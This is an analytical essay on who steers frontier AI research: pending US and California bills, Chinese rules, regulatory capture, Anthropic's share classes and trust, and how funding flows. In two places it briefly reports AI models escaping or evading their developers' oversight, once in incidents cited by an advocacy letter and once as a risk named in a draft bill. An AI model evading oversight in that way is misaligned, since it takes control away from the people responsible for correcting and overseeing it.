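American legislators spent most of 2026 debating rules on transparency and release. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have suspended state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, which followed on 23 July, would have required risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a draft that would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill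 would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that had gone further by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both bills would leave evaluation to independent organisations.

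The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. It is also the only one of the three that would let the government limit the pace of research. Under the act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, could hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as allowing it to ban fully automated AI research.

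The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. If none of the three proposals passes before a new Congress meets in January 2027, their sponsors will have to start again.

### California's proposed limit on research compute

On 7 December 2026 California legislators introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). One of them, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, comes closer to controlling the research agenda than any law now in force. It would apply to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and had trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and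 colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would begin in April 2027.

The first is a ceiling on the percentage of a company's compute that it may spend on frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. If the ceiling forced a lab to cut this share from 66 to 20 percent (the figures in Dean and Larsen's example), progress in Gan's model, with *ε* at one half, would slow to about 55 percent of its earlier speed (the square root of 20/66). But the ceiling would not limit total compute, so a lab that acquired 3.3 times as much could return to its old speed without breaking the rule.

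The other limit is a waiting period that begins after the last change to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During that time the company could train the model further, evaluate it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Customers might therefore get to use a new model before the company's own capability researchers. Regulation usually works the other way and lets a company use a model as it likes until it wants to sell it.

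The bill would also require monthly, independently verifiable reports on how companies divide compute among reducing risk, research and serving customers, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Even if the legislature dropped both limits, these reports would give outsiders much of the information they now lack about labs' priorities. Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project, so when they say they hope it will slow development, they are partly stating its purpose. The bill has not yet passed the legislature.

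### China

China's rules on release also exempt research. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, do not apply to companies and institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China. Providers that do offer it to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion.

Draft export controls that China published on 16 October 2026 cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would apply to deploying restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed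 technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The controls concern where finished technology may go, but they could also affect research if a lab considered the list when choosing partners or deciding whether to publish.

Governments can also use state planning to name work they want done. The 2017 AI plan from China's State Council set a goal of leading the world by 2030 and listed fields to develop. The science ministry then named companies to lead national platforms: Baidu for self-driving vehicles, Alibaba for managing cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.

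The plans' effect on companies' research is less clear. All four companies already had a commercial interest in their assigned fields. DeepSeek, whose models drew worldwide attention in early 2025, was not among them, and a hedge fund had financed it. A plan can also follow research that companies have already begun. Showing that the state led would require finding projects that a company took up after a plan appeared and had not previously intended to pursue.

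### How well the hypothesis holds

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Earliest stage reached | What officials can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Training | Demand information; require risk reduction; restrict or withdraw a model |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Laws, New York's from January 2027 | Internal use | Demand information |
| US order of June 2026 | Voluntary framework | Shortly before release | Examine models early |
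| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls | Agree deadlines, without penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposal | Evaluation before release | Require evaluation; block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Evaluation before release | Withhold approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Development | Limit growth in capabilities or inputs; block models |
| California SB 27 | Bill | Research | Cap the compute share; delay internal use |
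| China's 2023 measures | Law | Release to the public | Require assessment and registration |
| China's export controls | Draft, with interim registration | Transfer abroad | Require registration now; restrict exports later |
| China's AI plans | Policy | Choice of direction | Name priorities and lead companies |

The hypothesis mostly holds for laws in force, at least if "release" includes transfers abroad. In several places, officials can keep a model from customers, but none of these laws caps research compute or orders a lab to pursue a topic. The main exception is access to information about unreleased models. European officials can learn of a model while it is still in training, and California's can learn about risks from models that a lab uses only internally. This may matter more than it seems, since in Aghion and Tirole's model, better-informed principals overrule their agents more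 often. But officials need enough technical staff to understand what the companies send them.

The proposals fit the hypothesis less well, because the SAFE AI Act and SB 27 would limit the pace of research. But they too would restrain labs without assigning them research topics. When a government wants a particular question studied, it usually pays for the work rather than ordering it. The US government has had a stronger option since 1950, when Congress passed the Defense Production Act so that the president could make companies put defence orders ahead of others. Biden's order on training runs relied on that act.

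A table of this kind can overstate government influence by including powers that officials never use, or understate it by leaving out research that a lab dropped because it expected trouble. To measure a law's effect, a researcher could compare a lab's plans before and after the law applied, using a similar lab that the law didn't cover as a control. Such a control is hard to find because there are few frontier labs and most sell in the same markets.

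### Where officials' agenda comes from

A government with wide powers may still use them for ends that companies suggested. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries commonly obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Later writers call the result regulatory capture. If it happened in AI, officials would act less independently than a list of their powers implies.

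For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how regulatory capture might occur. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine control over information. These counts indicate which routes the experts worry about, but not how often companies succeeded, because the researchers did not trace any policy to its origin.

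Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, went to the record of what legislators heard. The study covers six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation and then grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. Lukes's idea that power can shape what people take their interests to be guided the work. Three beliefs recurred among industry witnesses and senators:

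- AI will bring tremendous benefits, such as cures for cancer.
- Its development is inevitable.
- American companies build AI that carries American values, so heavy regulation would help foreign rivals.

Leach argues that these beliefs came from industry and made strong regulation seem futile or unpatriotic. Some examples fit this argument well. In the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, noted that experts had called for a pause in AI development, then said "I don't think it's going to happen". Such a belief could keep a question off the agenda without anyone voting against it.

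It is harder to establish who influenced whom. Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker using the image of AI as a genie out of its bottle at the first hearing, and an executive from the chip company Nvidia saying at the third that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle". The largest estimate of AI's benefits, $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Senators and executives may both have taken such ideas from the press or from earlier arguments about the internet.

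The study's figures should also be read with caution. Leach writes that witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but counts 21 witnesses in one place and 16 in another, ten of them from industry. Ten is a clear majority of 16 but slightly under half of 21. The appendix labels two academics, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as partly from industry, although Bengio too had signed the pause letter. Leach chose representative quotations without counting how often each belief appeared, so a reader cannot tell how many senators resisted it.

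In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Labs could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine and said it had advocated these policies since June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and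 arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than under existing law.

Comparing that draft with later bills would show what legislators took from it. By December, Anthropic had not got its way on state laws, since all three congressional proposals left stronger state rules in place. Two of the three relied on independent evaluators, as Anthropic wanted, but the FRONTIER Act already had independent audits in July, and legislators may have drawn the idea from several sources. In September, Schiff welcomed the biggest companies' "clamoring for regulation" and called placing independent monitors inside them one of the most promising suggestions (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). That could be regulatory capture, or Schiff could have found a good proposal that he would have backed whoever made it.

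*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), a study of lobbying in general, followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington over four years and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Usually nothing changed, which favoured whoever benefited from existing policy. This is not very reassuring for AI, because as long as no federal law limits frontier research, a lab that wants to keep its freedom needs only to help prevent agreement on one.

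### Should governments have more control?

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that firms discover which technologies work by trying competing ideas in the market. If the government owned part of the AI industry, in his view, officials would have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. Those political choices would replace experiments and harm competition. Thierer was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump's officials had discussed taking stakes.

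The argument is strongest against powers that would let officials choose research directions. It is weaker against a safety standard that applies to every large lab, and Thierer accepts broad taxes and generally applicable regulations as better ways to deal with concerns about AI. A limit on research compute falls between the two, because labs would still choose which technical ideas to pursue but would have less compute to test them.

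A practical objection is that law moves too slowly, since companies can revise a voluntary standard faster than Congress can amend a statute. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier congressional task force, as Duball reports. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the White House accord as a path towards self-regulation, though it left other questions unanswered.

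Companies can also abandon a safety commitment faster than governments can. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, joined consumer and AI safety organisations in a letter asking the Senate to let the government, not companies, set enforceable standards. The groups pointed to incidents that summer in which AI models escaped oversight. They argued that voluntary transparency extends only as far as companies allow, and called for mandatory, independent audits. OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of compute to its Superalignment team illustrates the problem, since nobody outside the company could enforce it.

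Not all supporters of binding rules want government to run the research. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, presented it as clear rules plus "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Much depends on who employs the outside evaluators. Government evaluators inside a lab would give officials their own knowledge of the research, if the government could recruit people able to judge it. Evaluators paid by the lab might be easier to recruit, but they would have a reason to keep the lab as a client.

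## Who controls the companies: charters, votes and investors' leverage

No law in force specifies what a frontier lab must study, so the company decides. Its charter determines who elects the directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The charter doesn't show who allocates the compute, but it does help rule out some forms of control. For instance, an investor who cannot elect or remove any directors has to influence the research in some other way.

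Four questions bring out most of what matters in a control document:

- Who elects each director, and who can remove one?
- Which matters do shareholders vote on, and how large a majority does each need?
- Who chooses the people who hold special votes, and what would end those votes?
- Who has put in money without receiving a vote, and what did they receive instead?

Control of a company often depends on contracts that outsiders never see. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026), examines the charter that Anthropic had before it sold shares to the public. The charter mentioned a voting agreement that the company had not published, and the trust's agreement was not public either. In earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61 percent of the directors or the one director elected by preferred shareholders (investors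 from earlier funding rounds). The list of those decisions was in another unpublished agreement.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic's registration statement of 26 October 2026 is a useful example because it separates financial stakes from voting power almost completely. The shares began trading on 19 November.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
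| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | General matters and the other directors, with 50.1 percent of the votes | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | None |
| A | The public, the founders and others | The same matters as Class F, with the remaining 49.9 percent | Yes |
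| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The trust's share matters most for electing the board. Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They now elect four of the seven. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms, and that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Shareholders have no part in that choice. The four current trustees come from global health, central banking, national security policy and physics. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the trustees may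 have the right to choose the directors without knowing enough to judge the research those directors approve.

Accounts of the trust's power beyond elections appear to conflict. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trust acts through its directors. The charter that loops read required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust's directors time to object.

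A right to elect a majority also gives less control while a seat is empty. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and by late October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others. The charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, so for about five months the trust's appointees could not have outvoted the others.

The founders' share keeps its majority however many Class A shares are issued, and it elects the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, notes that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the share's votes, so any four control them. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. In a yes-or-no vote among seven people, this could happen only if someone abstained or had left.

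The founders' voting power is far greater than their stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, and that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a fund for public benefit. The company therefore has about 17 billion shares, of which the seven founders own roughly a tenth. All seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, but they would still hold the controlling vote.

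The filing warns buyers of Class A stock that they generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google have even less say because their shares, which made up 14.6 percent and 13.4 percent of the stock after the offering, carry no general votes. Class N shares usually turn into Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a buyer of Google's shares could vote them even though Google generally cannot. The exception for votes required by law is narrow. For example, Delaware law generally gives a class of shares a vote on a charter amendment that would worsen that class's rights.

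Investors had a little more formal power before the offering, when preferred shareholders elected one director of their own, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital, and common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The general vote, in which the founders have a majority, now fills all three seats.

### How founders and employees could overrule the trust

Mowshowitz's reading, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, depends on a rule about a single board seat. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), summarising a report by TechCrunch, describes how it works:

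1. One of the trust's four directors is the "designated" director.
2. The trust chooses someone for that seat, or tries to remove its holder without alleging misconduct.
3. The board's nominating committee may refuse to approve the choice or the removal.
4. If it refuses, the decision goes to a vote of the employees.

Employees vote through their Class E shares, which the founders do not hold. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that the company wanted a class of employee stock to break ties on some corporate issues.

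One seat can decide who controls the board because the trust's majority is only four to three. Suppose the designated director begins to side with the three directors the founders elected, and the trust tries to remove that director. If the committee refuses and the employees back it, the director stays and the founders' side has four of the seven votes. If the seat is empty, the committee and the employees could reject the trust's nominees, leaving the board split three to three. A tie-breaking vote for the chief executive, like the one in the earlier charter, would then give the founders' side the decision.

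The rule leaves the trust considerable power. The trust can still freely choose its other three directors, and it can remove the designated director for misconduct without anyone's consent. The founders and employees also seem to have a veto over this seat but no right to fill it.

The Nasdaq stock exchange normally requires listed companies to have independent directors choose board nominees, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic counts as one because the trust elects most of its board. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a founder, on the nominating committee, according to the Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She therefore helps decide whether the trust's choice goes to the staff.

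Some of these arrangements can end. The founders may give up their controlling share ten years after the offering, and they lose it if the number of founders at the company stays below three for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that only about a third of the seats came up for election each year. The trust would continue until 85 percent of ordinary shareholders voted to end it, or until it chose to step down and the board agreed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could already terminate the trust before the offering.

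### Counting decisive votes

A shareholder's percentage of the votes is a poor measure of their voting power. A shareholder with 49.9 percent may have far less power than one with 50.1 percent, and one with 10 percent may have as much as one with 20. The Banzhaf index measures how often each shareholder's vote is decisive. It considers every combination of shareholders with enough votes to win, and counts a shareholder as decisive in a combination if the others would lose without them. A shareholder's index is the number of combinations in which they are decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all shareholders.

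In a hypothetical company with four shareholders, P has 49.9 percent of the votes, Q and R have 20 percent each, and S has 10.1 percent. A proposal needs more than half the votes to pass.

| Winning combination | Votes (%) | Decisive holders |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q | 69.9 | P, Q |
| P, R | 69.9 | P, R |
| P, S | 60.0 | P, S |
| P, Q, R | 89.9 | P |
| P, Q, S | 80.0 | P |
| P, R, S | 80.0 | P |
| Q, R, S | 50.1 | Q, R, S |
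| P, Q, R, S | 100.0 | None |

P has six of the 12 decisive positions, an index of 50 percent. Q, R and S have two each, or 16.7 percent. S has as much power as Q with about half the shares, because P needs only one of the three for a majority and can lose only if all three unite.

If S sells 0.2 percent to P, P has 50.1 percent and wins every vote alone. P is then decisive in every winning combination and nobody else is decisive in any, so P's index rises to 100 percent. Anthropic's founders are in the same position in a general vote, as long as four of them agree. Among the seven founders, each has an index of one seventh. If every founder voted by tossing a coin, any one of them would decide the result when the other six split evenly, which happens in 20 cases out of 64, or 31 percent.

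Changing the required majority changes how power is divided, even if nobody trades a share. If the original four shareholders needed 85 percent to pass a decision, only two combinations would win: P, Q and R, or all four. P, Q and R are decisive in both, so each would have a third of the power and S would have none. P's 49.9 percent would give it no more power than Q's 20 percent. Working out who controls a company therefore requires knowing what majority its charter sets for each kind of decision.

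The index also measures how much power the designated seat at Anthropic could have. If the trust's four directors always vote together, they win every time and have 100 percent of the power. If the designated director votes independently, the board has two blocs of three and one single director. Any two of these can outvote the third, so the single director and the two blocs each have a third of the power.

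These figures describe the voting rules and do not predict how directors will behave. The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but real directors share information, friends and a legal duty to the company. A designated director who nearly always agreed with the trust's other appointees would rarely decide a vote. The directors the trust elected may also side with management on most questions, and the trust's majority would then make little difference to the research.

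### The other labs

| Company | Legal form | Who has most say over the board | What other investors have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | The trust, then the founders | A minority of general votes, or none |
| OpenAI (terms of October 2025) | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit | The OpenAI Foundation | Shares; for Microsoft, also a licence to the technology |
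| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Ordinary company | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Shares with one vote or none |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Mark Zuckerberg | A minority of the votes |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Ordinary company | Elon Musk | Shares with fewer votes |
| Alibaba | Ordinary company | A partnership of senior managers | A vote on the partnership's nominees |

OpenAI's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, has more formal power over the company's board than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic's. OpenAI began as a non-profit, later added an arm that limited investors' profits, and became a public benefit corporation in October 2025 after a long fight over its restructuring. At that point the foundation owned about 26 percent of the stock but could appoint and remove every director. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the foundation's safety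 committee could halt a model's release, and that directors would disregard shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters.

Two features weakened this arrangement. The boards of the foundation and the company had almost the same members, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been supervising themselves. The committee's best-defined power was also over releases rather than research. OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general may not be permanent. In June 2026, Fortune quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change them because its structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price.

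Microsoft can benefit from OpenAI's research without controlling the company's board. Under the October 2025 terms, it had about 27 percent of OpenAI's stock and a licence to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. The licence does not let Microsoft choose what OpenAI researches, although OpenAI might prefer lines of work whose results it did not have to share.

At the other American companies, control rests mainly with founders. Page and Brin own Alphabet shares that carry ten votes each, and in recent years they have together held just over half of the votes. Neither has a majority alone, so their power on the Banzhaf index depends on whether they vote together and how many other large blocs there are. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, which has no separate board for outside shareholders to elect. According to the investment site Webull, Zuckerberg controls about 60 percent of Meta's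 votes, and Musk holds SpaceX shares with extra votes. Neither company has a trust or foundation that could dismiss its founder.

Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, resembles Anthropic in giving a special group power over board seats. The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers that chooses its own new members, may nominate a simple majority of the directors. If shareholders reject a nominee, the partnership can install someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this right requires a 95 percent vote at a shareholders' meeting, compared with the 85 percent that could end Anthropic's trust. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who are outsiders, Alibaba's partners run the business. The size of the Chinese state's shareholdings is also a poor guide to its influence, because state bodies sometimes take golden shares, very small stakes in technology companies that come with a board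 seat or a veto.

### Leverage without votes

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still attach conditions to their money. A condition's leverage depends on whether the company already has the money, whether it could get the same funding elsewhere, and whether the condition concerns research.

Staged funding passes the first of these tests, since the company is still waiting for the money. The chip maker AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the delivery and deployment of its chips reached set milestones. Google had offered another $20 billion, also subject to conditions. When Anthropic went public, AMD bought $2.5 billion of stock and Google about $10 billion, which counted towards what they had promised. Zinner explains that Anthropic no longer has to meet conditions to receive that $12.5 billion. Buying the shares therefore reduced the two suppliers' leverage,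 even though it made them larger owners.

AMD's remaining condition concerns the use of its chips. It does not require Anthropic to study anything in particular, but it could affect research indirectly, because engineers who adapt training software to a new chip have less time for other work, and some experiments run better on one kind of chip than another. Checking whether this happened would require comparing Anthropic's chip plans with the milestones' due dates.

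OpenAI is a clearer case of money changing a company. In 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion, which could have fallen to $20 billion if OpenAI had not completed its restructuring by the end of the year. The condition concerned OpenAI's legal form, and the contract does not show whether it also changed the company's research.

Suppliers of compute can hold several kinds of leverage at once. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to help pay the rent, and in November bought about $1 billion of its stock. The contracts set out what happens if Anthropic does not pay. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Even a supplier with strong rights might hesitate to use them, because a lab that cannot train models cannot pay its rent.

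Resource dependence theory suggests looking at what alternatives a lab has to each supplier. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners bought Anthropic's shares privately alongside the public offering, and five of the seven already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. With so many suppliers, a refusal by any one of them should matter less. But a lab cannot quickly move a large training run to a different kind of chip, so the supplier of a particular cluster may be hard to replace in the short term. A supplier could use that leverage without mentioning research, for example by delaying a delivery.

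Investors could also refuse to provide more money when the company next needs it. Anthropic is well placed to withstand a refusal for a while, because it expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales and had about $71 billion of contractual payments due in the twelve months after September. Its commitments total roughly $900 billion over a much longer period, so investors could gain leverage later if revenue fell short. The risk of a refusal might influence research well before one happened, because managers would want results that made the next round of funding easier.

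Once a company is listed, dissatisfied shareholders can sell their shares. Selling lowers the share price, which makes new capital more expensive and reduces the wealth of employees paid partly in stock. It takes no cash out of the company, since the buyers pay the sellers. But a lab whose staff could earn more at a rival might then put products ahead of slower research to raise its share price.

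Staff shares complicate Anthropic's employee vote for the same reason. Class E shares carry no claim on profits, but employees who vote with them may own other stock that does, so they may consider the share price as well as the company's mission when choosing between the trust and the nominating committee. OpenAI's staff had no formal vote when they helped to restore Altman in November 2023. Anthropic's charter gives employees one, but only on a few matters. The vote could protect the mission if the staff cared more about safety than the founders did, or weaken it if they cared more about the share price.

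### Do these structures make a difference?

*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer this. Lévesque, a law professor, wrote the study for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies. It compares three arrangements: Alphabet's ordinary company structure, Anthropic's public benefit corporation with a trust, and OpenAI's successive structures. The study describes each arrangement, compares it with what the company did, and considers how anyone could enforce the companies' missions. OpenAI also allows a comparison over time, because it has operated under three legal forms.

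Lévesque concludes that the three companies behave similarly despite their different structures. All three say that AI is too important to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, yet they "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and settle conflicts in favour of financial interest. Lévesque's explanation is that training and running AI systems requires so much money that companies have to keep raising capital. It is unclear whether any of them has the right incentives to put its mission first when doing so would hurt its finances.

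The law on public benefit corporations gives this argument some support. Directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose. This protects a board that gives up profit for safety from shareholder lawsuits it might otherwise face. But the law does not specify how much weight each interest should get, and in Delaware only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the members of the public whom the purpose is meant to benefit. xAI was also a public benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024.

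However, three companies are a small sample, and they compete in the same market. If they behave alike, their governance structures may be irrelevant, or they may matter but be too weak to overcome the competition. The need for capital is also an incomplete explanation. Alphabet can fund much of its AI research from its profits, so if it follows the market as closely as the others do, something besides fundraising must be influencing it. A stronger test would look for decisions in which the mission conflicted with financial interests and someone with formal authority defended the mission. Cases in which nobody raised the conflict would be weak evidence of whether the structure could have handled it.

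The companies argue that control by founders or a trust protects research that is slow to produce results. Anthropic's filing calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". When the plan to give them supervoting shares first became public, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that it was meant to insulate them from outside shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes that without extra votes, the founders' combined stake would have given them only a limited voice in a public company. Shareholders could then have replaced the directors who supported an expensive line of research before it produced anything.

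There is some evidence that founder control does not harm investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, American technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years on the market, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. The figures do not show that the share structure caused the difference, because founders of the most promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes. They also do not show whether companies used their freedom for patient research or for faster products, since either could produce high returns for shareholders.

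Protection from shareholders helps long-term research only if the people it protects want to do that research. Popular AI similarly says that Anthropic's arrangement could shield research from demands for quick returns, but also leaves decisions about safety and access to a small group. Zuckerberg's votes protect whatever he prefers, while Anthropic's trust is meant to add an outside check. That check can work only if the trust's directors are willing to oppose the founders and know when to do so.

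Even leaders who are free from shareholder pressure face competitors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that the company will admit outside evaluators but will not slow down on its own, because it believes any wider limit on pace must cover the whole industry. He also reads it to mean that the core of the company's business plan is using AI to speed up the development of better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its competitors if this fails. No shareholder imposed that plan. The founders control the general vote and the trust can elect most of the board, so together they could choose a slower pace without asking investors. They would have to accept the commercial cost and persuade enough staff to stay while competitors moved ahead.

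## Who pays for AI research, and how money steers it

Anthropic's founders could slow the company's research without asking shareholders, but the company would still owe money for compute it had already reserved. Financial obligations like this can limit a research agenda regardless of who holds the votes. Showing that money steers research requires finding out who pays how much, then tracing a payment to a change in what somebody studies. Many funding totals are available, though they often measure different things. Far fewer studies trace a payment to a research topic, and one of the most useful comes from medicine.

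Published figures on AI spending mix four quantities:

- Research spending is what an organisation uses up on research in a given period, mainly on salaries and compute.
- Capital spending buys things that last for years, such as data centres and chips.
- Money raised is what investors have paid in, whether or not the company has spent it.
- Future commitments are payments a company has agreed to make later, often on conditions.

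The same dollar can be counted in all four measures. Suppose a cloud company buys chips for $1 billion and also invests $1 billion in a lab, which agrees to rent those chips for $1 billion and later does so. This adds $1 billion to the cloud company's capital spending, and $1 billion each to the lab's money raised, its commitments and eventually its research spending. Adding these figures together gives $4 billion, although the lab has used only $1 billion of compute. Similar loops exist in the industry. Forlini notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, supply its compute and buy access to its models.

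### Totals for companies, governments and philanthropies

The table below gives recent figures from each kind of payer. The private investment figure comes from Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) distributes most of Britain's public research money. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, founded Schmidt Sciences.

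| Payer | Amount | Period | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | About $61 billion | 2025 | Research spending on all its products |
| Meta | About $57 billion | 2025 | Research spending on all its products |
| Alphabet | About $91 billion | 2025 | Capital spending |
| Meta | About $72 billion | 2025 | Capital spending |
| Anthropic | Nearly $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Compute and infrastructure, including for customers |
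| Investors in US AI companies | $109 billion | 2024 | Money raised |
| US civilian agencies | Roughly $3 billion | One year, mid-2020s | Public AI research budgets |
| European Commission | About €1 billion | Yearly target | Public AI funding |
| UKRI | £1.6 billion | Four years from 2026 | Public AI research budget |
| Coefficient Giving | $40 million | One call in 2025 | Grants for technical AI safety |
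| Schmidt Sciences | $125 million | Five years from 2022 | Grants in its AI2050 programme |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion | One year from March 2026 | Planned spending on all its causes |

Companies clearly spend far more on AI research than public agencies and philanthropies do, but the ratio is hard to estimate. Alphabet's research budget also pays for phones and self-driving cars, and its data centres run web searches as well as experiments. Even Anthropic's compute bill covers both research and serving customers. But if only a third of that bill were for research, three months of it would match what American civilian agencies spend on AI research in a year. In 2021 a national commission urged Congress to raise the agencies' AI research budget to $32 billion a year by 2026.

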